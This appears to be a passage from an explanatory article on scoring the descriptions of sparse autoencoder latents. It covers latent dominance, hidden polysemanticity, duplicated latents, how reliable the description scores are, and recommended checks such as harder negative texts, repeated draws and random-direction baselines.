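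An SAE's average score usually gives every latent equal weight, although some account for much more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang call a latent's share of the total activation on an input its dominance. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 60%. Across the SAEs they studied, each with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

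They start by describing a good set of latents as a whole, which they call a basis of atomic interpretable units. Latents and concepts should correspond one to one. The set should also cover all the relevant concepts, have no unused latents, and need only a few latents for each input.

They tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs with DAME. In the most dominant quarter of latents, the judge put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. About 65% of the SAEs showed a difference in this direction. The difference was largest for the BatchTopK design, at 5.9 percentage points, but two other designs showed a slight difference the other way.

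Zhang and Wang describe this as hidden polysemanticity. The difference persisted when they compared latents that were active equally often, and also appeared in artificial SAEs with known concepts. But the difference is small, at 2.3 points, and a latent for a single concept could also get a lower ranking score if how strongly it activates depends on something difficult to put into words.

The researchers also found more duplication among dominant latents, whose output vectors were more often nearly parallel to those of other latents. In one SAE, one latent activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times. Adding either latent's output vector to the model's activations raised the score for "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. Descriptions based on their top examples would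 make the two latents look like separate concepts, even though they had similar effects in this test.

### The case for keeping the scores

Scores do contain information about whether a description fits its neuron. PRISM's descriptions scored lower when they were shuffled between neurons, and the control with random token vectors scored near chance. Scoring also takes little enough compute to use on millions of latents, while experiments on a model's output currently take too much. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend using scores more carefully rather than abandoning them.

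Comparing SAEs is also easier than judging one latent. If noise gives each latent's score a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 250 latents has a standard error of 0.016, provided the errors are independent. Scoring the SAEs with the same fixed pipeline can also cancel errors that affect every latent. In the table of draws above, average simulation scores range from −0.13 to 0.52, but the difference between Pythia and Apertus on the same draw is at most about 0.07.

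A fixed pipeline doesn't make the test itself a good one, though. If the non-activating texts are all random, an SAE with broadly described latents could score too well every time. The evidence in this section supports several checks:

- **Use harder non-activating texts.** For a tennis latent, these could be texts about other sports, or about tennis elbow. The activating texts should include weaker examples, and none of the test texts should be ones the describing model has already read.
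- **Repeat the draw.** Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with an ICC below 0.5 as unreliable. Averaging several draws helps if they agree at least a little. With the ICCs for Pythia, it would take about 14 draws to reach 0.75 for detection and 6 for fuzzing, but no practical number would be enough for simulation or purity.
- **Use several corpora, with several draws from each.** Test each description on the other corpora as well as the one it came from.
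- **Score random directions in the same way.** Random directions in BERT had patterns as often as neurons did, so the useful figure is how far a real direction's score exceeds theirs.
- **Score an untrained copy of the network.** If its latents do equally well, check whether the trained network's latents respond to more than single tokens.

These checks are practical for a sample of latents. Van der Ben and colleagues made about 24,000 calls to a language model in total for their experiments on Pythia.
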